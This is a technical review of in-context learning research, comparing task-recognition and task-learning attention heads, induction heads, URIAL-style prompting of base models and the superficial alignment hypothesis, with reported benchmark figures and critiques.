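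The separation depends on scoring heads by comparing the correct label with the wrong ones and dividing by the length. A simpler method ranks heads in two lists, one by how much they raise all the labels and the other by how much they raise the correct one. Both lists consisted largely of recognition heads, and removing the supposed learning heads did not reduce the model to guessing among the labels.

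Yang and colleagues also changed the demonstrations to disable one ability at a time:

- They scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, turning "I like it" into "tkl iieI", and kept the labels. Removing the learning heads now made little difference, while removing the recognition heads was as harmful as before.
- They kept the texts and replaced the labels with numbers. Removing the recognition heads now had little effect, while removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy.

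In the Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on film reviews also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on two entailment datasets, whose labels are words such as "true" and "false". Removing them had much less effect on film reviews when the labels were numbers, so these heads seem to help the model produce certain kinds of label rather than identify the task.

### Adding the heads' outputs to other prompts

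In another experiment, Yang and colleagues built one vector from the recognition heads and one from the learning heads, and added each to prompts without demonstrations. On classification, the recognition vector restored accuracy to about the few-shot level and the learning vector helped less, except in the two Qwen models, where the vectors did equally well. Yang and colleagues conclude that models do badly without demonstrations mainly because they don't answer with the labels.

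This comparison understates the learning heads' effect because each vector is an average over 50 prompts with different correct answers. If head B outputs (0.3, −0.3, 2) when the answer is "positive" and (−0.3, 0.3, 2) when it is "negative", its effects on the labels cancel out in the average. Head A's output is the same in both cases, so averaging doesn't change it. We would therefore expect a weak learning vector even if the learning heads fully determine which label the model chooses.

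The order reversed when the task was to write a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words. Another language model rated the reviews from 0 to 10, and the learning vector improved the ratings more than the recognition vector did. Book reviews with a much wider range of sentiments, such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic", gave similar results. In Yi-34B, however, adding vectors made the film reviews worse. In the Qwen models, reviews written with the learning vector were rated higher than few-shot reviews, but so were reviews written with no demonstrations, because the few-shot reviews sometimes had the wrong sentiment.

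Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lack of a fixed label set, which leaves less to recognize. The better reviews are still weak evidence that the models learned a new mapping, because the prompt already states the sentiment and the models presumably knew from pretraining what a positive review is.

### Two meanings of recognition

Pan and colleagues define recognition to include applying what the model learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues limit it to identifying the label set, and they count any preference for the right label as learning, wherever it comes from.

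| What the model does | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limits its answer to "positive" or "negative" | recognition | recognition |
| Chooses "positive" because it already knows what praise looks like | recognition | learning |
| Chooses "foo" because the demonstrations pair praise with "foo" | learning | learning |

The second row matters most because it covers much of what happens in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The learning heads could be applying knowledge from pretraining, in which case the experiments would show two stages of recognition.

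The learning heads attend mainly to the new input, while the recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels. In Llama 3 8B, the learning heads are also earlier, at layer 17 of 32 on average, compared with layer 26 for the recognition heads. The correct label overtakes the wrong ones after only a few layers, long before the labels as a group overtake unrelated words. This order makes sense if the model judges the review's sentiment first and puts that judgement into the right words later, but it would be odd if the model had to identify a task before learning it.

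Where a head attends doesn't reliably show what it contributes. The new input comes after the demonstrations, so its hidden states may already contain information from them. Wang separated heads that support the right answer from heads that suppress it, and found that the suppressing heads attend less to the demonstrations' labels and more to punctuation. But in 20 of 27 cases, most of the suppressing heads' effect came from the content of the demonstrations and the new input.

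The tests with altered demonstrations address the question more directly, but none settles it. Scrambling the demonstrations leaves the new review readable, so heads that apply old knowledge should still be useful. Removing the learning heads made little difference, which counts against the view that they apply old knowledge, but only if the model was still doing better than guessing on the scrambled prompts. Otherwise, removing them could not have lowered its accuracy any further.

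When the labels are numbers, the model has to use the pairing, and the learning heads still mattered. But the model also has to judge whether the new review is favourable, and these heads may provide only that judgement. The numbers were also not fully arbitrary, because "negative" was always 0 and "positive" always 1, which matches the bias that Pan and colleagues had found.

Experiments with reversed labels could have settled the question, but Yang and colleagues don't specify whether they count the usual or the reversed answer as correct. They report that removing the learning heads raises accuracy when the labels are reversed. If the reversed answer counts as correct, the heads were pushing the model towards the usual answer, and so were applying old knowledge. If the usual answer counts as correct, the heads were helping the model follow the demonstrations.

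A better test would be to remove the learning heads from the model and give it prompts with random labels, where any accuracy above guessing has to come from pretraining. If that accuracy disappears, the heads apply knowledge from pretraining. Repeating the test with symbols as labels, randomly reassigned for every prompt, would show whether the same heads are also needed to learn new mappings.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

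Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, were the main candidate for explaining in-context learning before anyone tried to separate recognition heads from learning heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models and for more than literal copying.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head, at a repeated token, attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of induction heads was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But heads' induction and function-vector scores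 were correlated, and function-vector heads were typically at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

Because of this correlation, removing induction heads also removes some heads that produce function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

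The earlier research had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. A head can evidently help a model use a long text without helping much with few-shot tasks.

The two types of head may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Their suggestion doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads.

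Yang and colleagues found that removing induction heads was about as damaging as removing recognition heads, which is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result because the experiments differed. Yang and colleagues define induction heads by how much attention the last token pays to the demonstrations' labels. Heads that attend to labels are likely to output something related to labels, so part of the overlap between induction and recognition heads follows from this definition. They also didn't exclude function-vector heads when they removed induction heads. However, they incorrectly cite Yin and Steinhardt as having found a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads.

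The distinction between induction heads and function-vector heads doesn't match the distinction between task recognition and task learning. A head could have a high function-vector score because it promotes the right kind of answer, the specific correct answer, or both.

Induction heads can even contribute to task learning. The small transformers trained by Gibson and colleagues used one to predict sequences from unfamiliar Markov chains. Whether induction heads help with learning depends on the task. In a Markov chain, the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state are direct evidence about what comes next. In a sentiment prompt, "Sentiment:" precedes every label, so copying what followed it promotes both labels without favouring the right one.

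### Heads that match the new input to the demonstrations

A head could favour the right label by copying only from demonstrations that resemble the new input. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes how heads of this kind work in prompts with labels such as "foo" and "bar":

1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each demonstration's sentence into the hidden state of the label that follows it.
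2. In the upper layers, about ninety heads, called readers, compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the labels that match.

To test this, the researchers changed the sentence in one demonstration to one from a different class but kept the label. In Qwen3 4B, copying the outputs of twenty reader heads from the changed run into the original run reproduced about 60% of the change's effect on the answer. These heads therefore transmit information about how sentences and labels are paired, which is required for task learning as Pan and colleagues define it.

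Yang and colleagues' method might still classify many of these reader heads as recognition heads. A typical reader prefers matching labels only slightly, by a ratio of roughly 1.35 to 1. With the output vectors from the earlier example, such a head would contribute about 0.57 to the right label and 0.43 to the wrong one. Its learning score would be 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.41. Dozens of these heads together can determine the answer, even though each one mostly raises both labels.

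When the labels are real words, the readers carry the part of the model's preference that follows the demonstrations, while the part that follows the words' meaning comes largely from elsewhere. In Qwen3 4B, removing most of the MLPs lowered the margin for the right answer, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 3.8 with meaningful labels and by 1.1 with symbols. This supports a separation between new mappings and old knowledge, but the two are not divided between two groups of attention heads.

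Some heads also reduce the influence of the label words' meaning. In Qwen3 models, the number of these heads rose from 23 at 0.6 billion parameters to 74 at 8 billion, and the margin in favour of exchanged labels rose from about zero to 1.05. This may help explain why the larger models tested by Jerry Wei and colleagues followed reversed labels more readily, though the evidence comes from four sizes of one model family.

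Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, also locates part of recognition outside the attention heads. The prompts pair people with sports or foods, and Kim copied activations between them in nine models. Outputs of late MLPs carried the type of task, such as naming a sport. Copying them from a prompt of the same type preserved the full benefit of the demonstrations, while copying them from a prompt of a different type preserved about 1% of it. To transfer a particular pair, such as Tim and basketball, Kim had to copy the whole hidden state, and this worked 62% of the time. The hidden state includes what the MLPs added, so this doesn't isolate a second mechanism. Recalling that Tim goes with basketball is also easier than applying a rule to a new input. Removing any single head had an effect of at most about 4%, but that doesn't rule out a role for large groups of heads like the readers.

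A head's role may also change with the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B several facts and an instruction to check one of them. They then added a vector in an early layer, which made the models check a different fact even though the instruction stayed the same. The same later heads responded more to the new fact and influenced other parts of the model differently. These were not few-shot prompts, but a similar effect could partly explain why Yang and colleagues' learning heads vary so much between datasets.

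## Why format and tone can turn a base model into an assistant

Most of the experiments so far used tasks with short, definite answers, but people usually want an assistant that replies sensibly to whatever they ask. Developers normally produce one by fine-tuning a base model on good responses and on people's preferences, but a prompt with a few example replies can produce much of the same behavior.

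A base model often doesn't answer a bare question. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), it tends instead to repeat the question, add further questions, supply some background, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. These are reasonable ways to continue a text. "What are some common types of renewable energy?" could be the first line of a school worksheet, followed by more questions, or the heading of a web page, followed by a paragraph about the climate.

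### How three examples can settle what kind of text this is

According to the recognition explanation, the examples are evidence that the text is a transcript of a helpful assistant. As in the theory of Xie and colleagues, each example multiplies the odds that the text is such a transcript by how many times more probable the example is there than in other text.

Suppose that the odds start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that 60% of the answers in assistant transcripts have a certain friendly and orderly style, compared with 3% of the answers in other texts. An answer in this style then favours the transcript by 20 to 1. Correctness is much weaker evidence, because worksheets, encyclopedias and forums also contain mostly correct answers. If 90% of answers are correct in assistant transcripts and 60% elsewhere, a correct answer favours the transcript by only 1.5 to 1 (and a wrong one counts against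 it by 4 to 1). All these numbers are invented. After n examples,

```
odds  =  (1 / 99) × 20^n      from format and tone
odds  =  (1 / 99) × 1.5^n     from correct content
```

| Examples | Format and tone only | Correct content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 1.5% | 23% |
| 2 | 80% | 2.2% | 90% |
| 3 | 99% | 3.3% | 99.6% |

If correct content were the only evidence, it would take twelve examples to make it more likely than not that the document is a transcript. The answers could matter a great deal to a reader and still be weak evidence of what kind of document they come from.

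The calculation exaggerates the effect of the later examples because it treats the examples as independent. If the first answer on a web page is friendly and orderly, the second probably is too, whoever wrote the page, so the second example is weaker evidence than the first.

### Where a tuned model departs from its base model

If an assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining, fine-tuning should mostly change how answers are worded. Lin and colleagues tested this by recording a tuned model's answer to a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

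Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were often stylistic words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or words that introduce a refusal. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were the base model's first choices. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters.

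These percentages make the two models look more alike than they would be in use. Some tokens, such as the end of a long word, are easy for almost any language model to predict. The base model was also given the tuned model's answer up to that point at every step. On its own, it would depart from that answer at the first disagreement. If disagreements were equally likely at every token, the chance of matching ten tokens in a row would be about 8%.

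The two models disagreed mostly at the start of a reply. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. This fits the recognition explanation, since the first words of a reply are evidence about what kind of text it is. Lin and colleagues note that a base model can give a fluent answer once the reply begins with "Thank you for asking! The". A few opening words can therefore partly replace the examples.

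### Styled examples compared with relevant ones

Lin and colleagues then tried to turn a base model into an assistant by prompting alone. Their prompt, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), has about 1,000 tokens and stays the same for every question. It contains a system prompt describing a helpful and responsible assistant, and three example questions with answers that are friendly, well organised and careful about harmful requests.

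They compared URIAL with two other kinds of few-shot prompt. One used ordinary examples with plain answers. The other used the examples most similar to each new question, retrieved from a collection of about 800,000. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored replies to harmful requests for safety. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

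| Prompt or model | Average | Average without safety | Safety | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, simple template | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.72 | 4.03 | 2.17 | 157 |
| URIAL | 4.33 | 4.34 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Fine-tuned chat model | 4.47 | 4.36 | 5.00 | 247 |

URIAL's three fixed examples usually have nothing to do with the question, yet they did better than the retrieved examples. This suggests that relevant content isn't what counts most. But more than half of URIAL's lead comes from safety, and its prompt includes an example of a refusal and instructions to avoid harmful content. Without the safety score, the lead shrinks from 0.61 to about 0.3 points.

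The number and choice of examples made little difference. Llama-2-70B scored 3.33 with the simple template, 4.62 with the system prompt and a single example, and 4.74 with the full URIAL prompt. Replacing all three examples changed Mistral-7B's score only from 4.63 to 4.64. With eight examples, Llama-2-7B became much safer but scored slightly lower on everything else. One would expect a quick plateau like this if the examples only have to identify a familiar kind of text.

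URIAL changes the style, the system prompt and the treatment of harmful requests at once, so these scores can't isolate the effect of style. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20 question-answer pairs in different styles, then measured how much each version raised a base model's scores when it was the only example in the prompt. The original answers raised the average score by 0.18 points, a friendlier tone by 0.54, and a combination of friendly tone, clear structure and greater length by 1.02.

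The questions were the same in every version, so the improvement must come from rewriting the answers. Style doesn't explain all of it, however, because a longer answer usually contains more information. The choice of pairs also mattered. Hua and colleagues had selected the 20 pairs that helped most before rewriting, and random pairs helped less when rewritten in the same way.

Tone was not enough to make the model safe. Examples of replies to harmful requests raised the safety score by 1.93 points in their original form, but by only 0.31 after GPT-4o rewrote them in the combined style. The rewriting may have weakened the refusals. If so, the original examples worked because of their content, which showed an assistant refusing.

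### Taking the prompt apart

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the URIAL prompt to find out which ones it needs. They tested it on 100 ordinary questions and 100 about safety, and GPT-4o judged the answers. By "format" they mean only the text that separates questions from answers, in this case Markdown headings and other Markdown symbols. The results for Llama-2-70B were as follows.

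| Parts of the prompt | Without format markers | With format markers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.12 | 2.98 |
| System prompt | 1.74 | 3.81 |
| Examples | 4.73 | 4.79 |
| System prompt and examples | 4.77 | 4.83 |

The examples alone produce nearly all of the improvement. Format markers add 0.86 points to a bare question but only 0.06 to a prompt with examples. The recognition explanation predicts this kind of overlap. In the illustration, evidence of 20 to 1 raises a probability from 1% to 17%, but it can add at most one percentage point to a probability of 99%. A part of the prompt may therefore seem useless only because the other parts have already made the task clear.

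Layout may still matter, because even the prompts with "examples alone" labelled each question "Query:" and each answer "Answer:". Huang and colleagues had removed the Markdown symbols, but every prompt with examples kept the regular alternation of questions and answers. Min and colleagues had found that classification prompts lose much of their benefit without format in this broader sense.

Llama-2-70B got the lowest score, 1.74, with the system prompt and no markers because it failed to reply in 161 of 200 cases and began again from "Query:". The system prompt introduces a list of conversations, so the model may have been continuing the list. The 7B and 13B models did not have this problem with the same prompt, so it is hard to predict from an instruction's wording alone how a base model will respond.

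Huang and colleagues also kept URIAL's three questions but replaced its answers with GPT-4's. This lowered the safety score from 4.97 to 3.50 in the 7B model and from 4.95 to 3.84 in the 13B model, but only from 5.00 to 4.92 in the 70B model. One of the three questions is a harmful request. URIAL's answer refuses it outright, while GPT-4's discourages the idea and offers advice. Adding one sentence of plain refusal to GPT-4's answer raised the scores to 3.88, 4.36 and 4.93.

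So the 70B model was almost as safe when the prompt had no example refusal to copy. This suggests that it could supply more of the assistant's behaviour itself, with help from the system prompt, while the smaller models relied more on an example of that behaviour. Copying a pattern from the prompt and recognising an assistant can produce similar replies, and the scores don't fully separate the two.

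### What the judges may be rewarding

A model that judges replies may mistake a confident and pleasant tone for quality. Lin and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4's choice between two replies 87.8% of the time and approved of 94.1% of its explanations. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) presents a method that needs far fewer demonstrations, and human raters broadly confirmed its automated scores too. These results support using model judges in place of people. But tone can sway people too, so their agreement doesn't show that a better score means a more capable assistant.

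Huang and colleagues therefore also used two tests whose answers a program can check. IF-Eval measures whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a length limit. Natural Questions measures factual knowledge. The table shows percentages for the base model alone, the same model with URIAL, and the fine-tuned chat model without a system prompt.

| Test and model size | Base | URIAL | Chat |
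|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval, 7B | 26.5 | 20.6 | 41.5 |
| IF-Eval, 13B | 30.0 | 25.0 | 44.3 |
| IF-Eval, 70B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions, 7B | 30.7 | 27.5 | 18.6 |
| Natural Questions, 13B | 36.3 | 30.2 | 21.8 |
| Natural Questions, 70B | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |

The two smaller models followed precise instructions less well with URIAL than with no prompt. URIAL also lowered scores on factual questions at every model size. Yet in the ablation, the judge rated the 7B model's factuality at 3.86 with URIAL and 2.21 with the question alone.

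Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. An answer on Natural Questions counts only if the correct answer appears in the first sentence, so a model that opens with a polite introduction can lose the point. A bare base model can also score well there and still be a poor assistant, for instance by giving the right answer and then repeating itself, which the judge would reasonably mark down. The IF-Eval result is harder to attribute to scoring, because IF-Eval tests something that users want from an assistant. URIAL seems to be much better at making a base model sound like an assistant than at making it do exactly what the user asked.

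A similar limit appears in conversations with more than one turn. On the second turn of MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of 10, the base Llama-2-70B scored 4.34 with URIAL and 2.88 without it, while the chat model scored 5.98.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the training that makes a base model helpful and harmless, then only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. This is close to the recognition explanation, except that fine-tuning changes the model permanently, while a prompt affects it for only one conversation.

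If the hypothesis is right, a small amount of training should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, which paired varied questions with answers in a uniform style. On 300 test questions, people judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as those of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, in 65%. The researchers also checked 50 replies themselves and judged that 44 met the requirements of the question and half were excellent.

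Quality mattered more than quantity in these experiments. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 forum answers, filtering the answers for quality and style raised its score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. But 13 training examples about harmful requests produced safe replies to only 6 of 10 malicious test requests. A model may have the knowledge to recognise such requests, but this much training did not reliably make it act on that knowledge.

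The results of later tests depend heavily on how "superficial" is defined. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines it as what a base model can gain from changing only its final layer, which turns hidden states into word scores. Changing that layer was enough to make replies safe and inoffensive, but it left a gap on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. The paper concludes that alignment involves more than superficial knowledge.

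Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge could be present in a base model without being accessible through the final layer. They instead measure the length of the shortest program that gets a given score from the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or new weights. A task is superficial for a model if a short program is enough to get a high score.

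By this measure, some improvements need only a very short program. Without adaptation, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 550 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Prompts, including URIAL, were the best of the very short programs, but their gains were modest. The top scores on IF-Eval required programs of more than a megabyte.

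That last result agrees with URIAL's poor performance on the same test, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that following instructions is only a matter of style. In the illustration, three examples multiply the odds of an assistant transcript by 8,000, which is about 13 bits of evidence, while a megabyte is about 8 million bits. The comparison is rough, because the programs include code and Vergara-Browne and colleagues may have missed shorter ones. Still, nothing suggests that a few stylistic choices would bring out the full ability.

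After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the scores. So post-training makes it easy to bring out abilities that would otherwise take a great deal of extra information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this as support for the hypothesis. Critics they cite, including Raghavendra and colleagues, think the hypothesis implies that a few training examples should be enough for the best possible performance, and found that they usually aren't. The two sides disagree more about what the hypothesis means than about the results.

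In the newest test, Laubrock (2026) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model. *Represented but misread* compared six base models with their post-trained versions on questions about a given text. Probes measured whether a model's hidden states contained the right answer, and the model's reply showed whether it used that information.

In every model, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, whether or not the statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. The probes also did well at distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI, but post-training made the models' answers on this task worse on average. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer.

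This supports the first half of the hypothesis, that most of the information is already there. It counts against the second half, at least if "format" means the style of a reply, because a change from a wrong answer to a right one isn't stylistic, even if the model had the information all along. Laubrock also found that in two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the weights responsible for the change on authorship were in early layers, so the change was not confined to the last steps of choosing words.

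### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

A prompt is not the only way to change a model's behaviour without training. In activation steering, an experimenter adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, much as in the experiments with function vectors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both methods with one equation. Examples provide evidence for a persona, while steering changes its prior probability:

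```
log odds of the persona  =  b  +  a·m  +  γ·N^(1−α)
```

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, m is the strength of steering, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. N is the number of examples, and γ is the evidence from the first one. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the assistant calculation. If α is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before.

With the earlier numbers for format and tone, b is log(1/99), or −4.6, and γ is log(20), or 3.0. If α is 0.3, three examples raise the probability of an assistant transcript to 87% instead of 99%. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would raise it to 98% and reduce the number of examples needed for even odds from 1.8 to 0.8, so one example would be enough instead of two.

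Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. They showed the model up to 128 examples of a persona answering whether it would make a certain statement, then asked the model a question of the same kind. They fitted the equation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average probabilities, leaving out some steering strengths each time. Its predictions for the omitted strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. It also predicted how many examples it took for the model to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

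In this experiment, only the pairing of answers with statements could have identified the persona, because every example is a question answered "Yes" or "No" and the persona answers "Yes" to half of the statements. So under the same theory, content can be decisive in one case and nearly irrelevant in another, depending on what distinguishes the candidate texts. Friendly formatting helps distinguish an assistant from a worksheet, but it wouldn't help distinguish an honest assistant from a dishonest one with the same format and tone.

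A good fit doesn't prove that the model is only recognising a persona. The equation also fit a sentiment task with rearranged labels, which requires task learning as Pan and colleagues define it. The main experiments used instruction-tuned models, so the same curve has not been shown to describe a base model becoming an assistant. Steering had no clear effect in one other model, and the pattern did not hold under very strong steering.

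*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence that base models already represent some personality traits. It extracted steering vectors for traits such as humour from checkpoints of the models OLMo-3 and Apertus. Vectors from very early in pretraining could still steer the final instruction-tuned versions. A prompt can therefore bring out such a trait without creating it, though being an assistant involves more than a few traits.

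### Base models that have already read assistants

The Llama 2 models date from 2023, when conversations with AI assistants were much rarer on the web than they are now. Newer pretraining data contain more of them, and some developers deliberately add question-answer data. Both raise the prior probability of an assistant transcript. If the prior odds are 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 99, three examples with correct content raise the probability to 77%, even without evidence from style. Format and tone would still matter, but much less.

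Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that base models differ widely in how often they try to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. They gave several models 500 bare mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini classify each reply. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it nearly a pure base model. It tried to answer more often when a template introduced the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

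Examples lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics tests from 38.2% with a bare question to 23.8% with four examples. With the template that helped DeepSeek, it scored zero. Its developers had included data from a chat model in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it was trained on questions and answers joined together without a template. If so, a bare question may already be the most familiar beginning for a worked answer, and any text placed before it would make the prompt less familiar.

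A base model can also have learned what an assistant transcript looks like without producing one by default. The LessWrong post *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* describes prompting the base version of DeepSeek v3.1 to write conversations between people and future AI assistants, which it did. The post also cites a report by Anthropic that an early checkpoint of Claude 4 sometimes produced text resembling published transcripts from an AI safety experiment. If the same happens with ordinary assistant conversations, a prompt like URIAL may lead the model to imitate particular AI systems as well as a generic helpful writer. It would then be difficult to tell how much of its behaviour comes from the three examples and how much from assistants that appeared in its pretraining data.

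## When the content of demonstration answers matters for assistants

URIAL's example answers have the right style, but they are also correct and match their questions. To test whether a base model needs correct, matching answers, an experimenter has to break the match between questions and answers, as Min and colleagues did with labels. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) did this for open-ended instructions.

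### Answers without questions, and answers to the wrong questions

Their main test was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, coding and extracting information from a text. The model answers each question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions, given in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), tell it to consider correctness as well as helpfulness. *GATEAU* (2024), which uses the same benchmark, cites over 80% agreement between such judges and people. But *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that model judges rating ideas were sensitive to style and poor at detecting differences in substance, so a high score may partly reflect style.

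Zhao and colleagues tested two base models with the three URIAL examples, and again with three more. In one condition, they shifted the answers by one place, so every answer stayed in the prompt but under the wrong question. In two others, they replaced each answer with the answer to a different question, from the same category in one condition and from another category in the other. The table shows the scores for the first reply.

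| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
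| Random answers, another category | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone give Mistral 89% and Llama 83% of the benefit of correct pairs. The remaining differences, 0.05 and 0.12 points, could easily be noise, since repeated runs with a tuned Mistral model had standard deviations of up to 0.17. This fits task recognition, because the models seem to need little more than a sample of how an assistant writes.

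However, removing the questions leaves some information about pairing. URIAL's answers typically begin by restating the question, so an answer that starts "Here are some common types of renewable energy" indicates what the user asked. A cleaner test would use answers that don't restate the question.

With six examples, the answers alone provide about half of the benefit (55% for Mistral and 47% for Llama). Going from three examples to six adds 0.44 and 0.86 points with correct pairs, but 0.08 and 0.15 with answers alone. This fits task learning better, because the pairs keep helping after the style is clear.

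The way Zhao and colleagues chose the extra examples weakens this evidence. They took 100 candidates from SkillMix, a dataset of instructions and answers written by a language model, and added each one separately to the URIAL prompt. They kept the candidate that gave the highest MT-Bench score, then repeated the search for the fifth and sixth examples. Every candidate paired an instruction with its own answer, so the search favoured examples that work well when correctly paired and on MT-Bench's 80 questions.

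On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that the search didn't use, the gains were small. A judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. The three extra examples raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.2% and Mistral's from 8.2% to 8.6%.

### Why mismatched answers do harm

Shifting the answers lowers Mistral's score with three examples from 6.99 to 5.04, well below its score with no examples. Under Pan and colleagues' equation for pure recognition, the score should not change, because the prompt still contains the same questions and answers. The drop shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't prove that the model learns how to answer from the pairs.

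A mismatched pair is also evidence about what kind of document the prompt is. In the earlier illustration, each answer in the right style favoured an assistant transcript by 20 to 1. Suppose that answers to the wrong question are 40 times as common in other texts, such as badly copied web pages, as they are in assistant transcripts. Each mismatched example then halves the odds that the prompt is a transcript. After three, the probability of a transcript is about 0.1%, compared with 1% at the start and 99% after three styled answers alone. With these invented numbers, the conditions rank in the same order as Mistral's scores, without any learning.

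A model could also learn from the mismatched pairs that a reply need not address the question. When every question is followed by the answer to the previous one, the model might even learn that pattern and answer the last example's question instead of the user's. That could explain why Llama scored only 2.13 with six shifted answers, but not why Mistral did slightly better with six than with three. Reading the replies would show whether either model had followed the pattern.

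Zhao and colleagues conclude that the right style is especially important, because answers from another category usually did the most harm. But the comparison doesn't isolate style, because a poem under a coding question is also a more obvious mismatch than the answer to another coding question. The ranking of the conditions also varied. With six examples, Llama did worse with shifted answers than with answers from another category, and Mistral did worse with random answers from the same category than with shifted ones. The results probably depend heavily on which answers were drawn.

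Mismatched answers can lower a model's score even when it already behaves as an assistant. In the same test, the tuned version of Mistral scored 7.92 with no examples, 7.58 with correct pairs, 7.53 with answers only and 6.09 with shifted answers. A failure to recognise an assistant transcript is unlikely to explain the 6.09, because training has already made the model act as an assistant by default. With questions only, it scored 4.29, and Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes tried to answer every question in the prompt.

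Nobody seems to have repeated the mismatch test on base models from 2025 or 2026. These models were probably trained on more conversations with assistants, so if the task recognition explanation is right, answers alone should add less to their scores.

### How decoding settings change the baseline

Without any examples, the base models score 6.52 and 6.25, which is surprisingly high for models that supposedly don't answer questions. Part of the explanation is decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, the program always chooses the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it chooses less probable tokens more often. A repetition penalty makes the program less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared.

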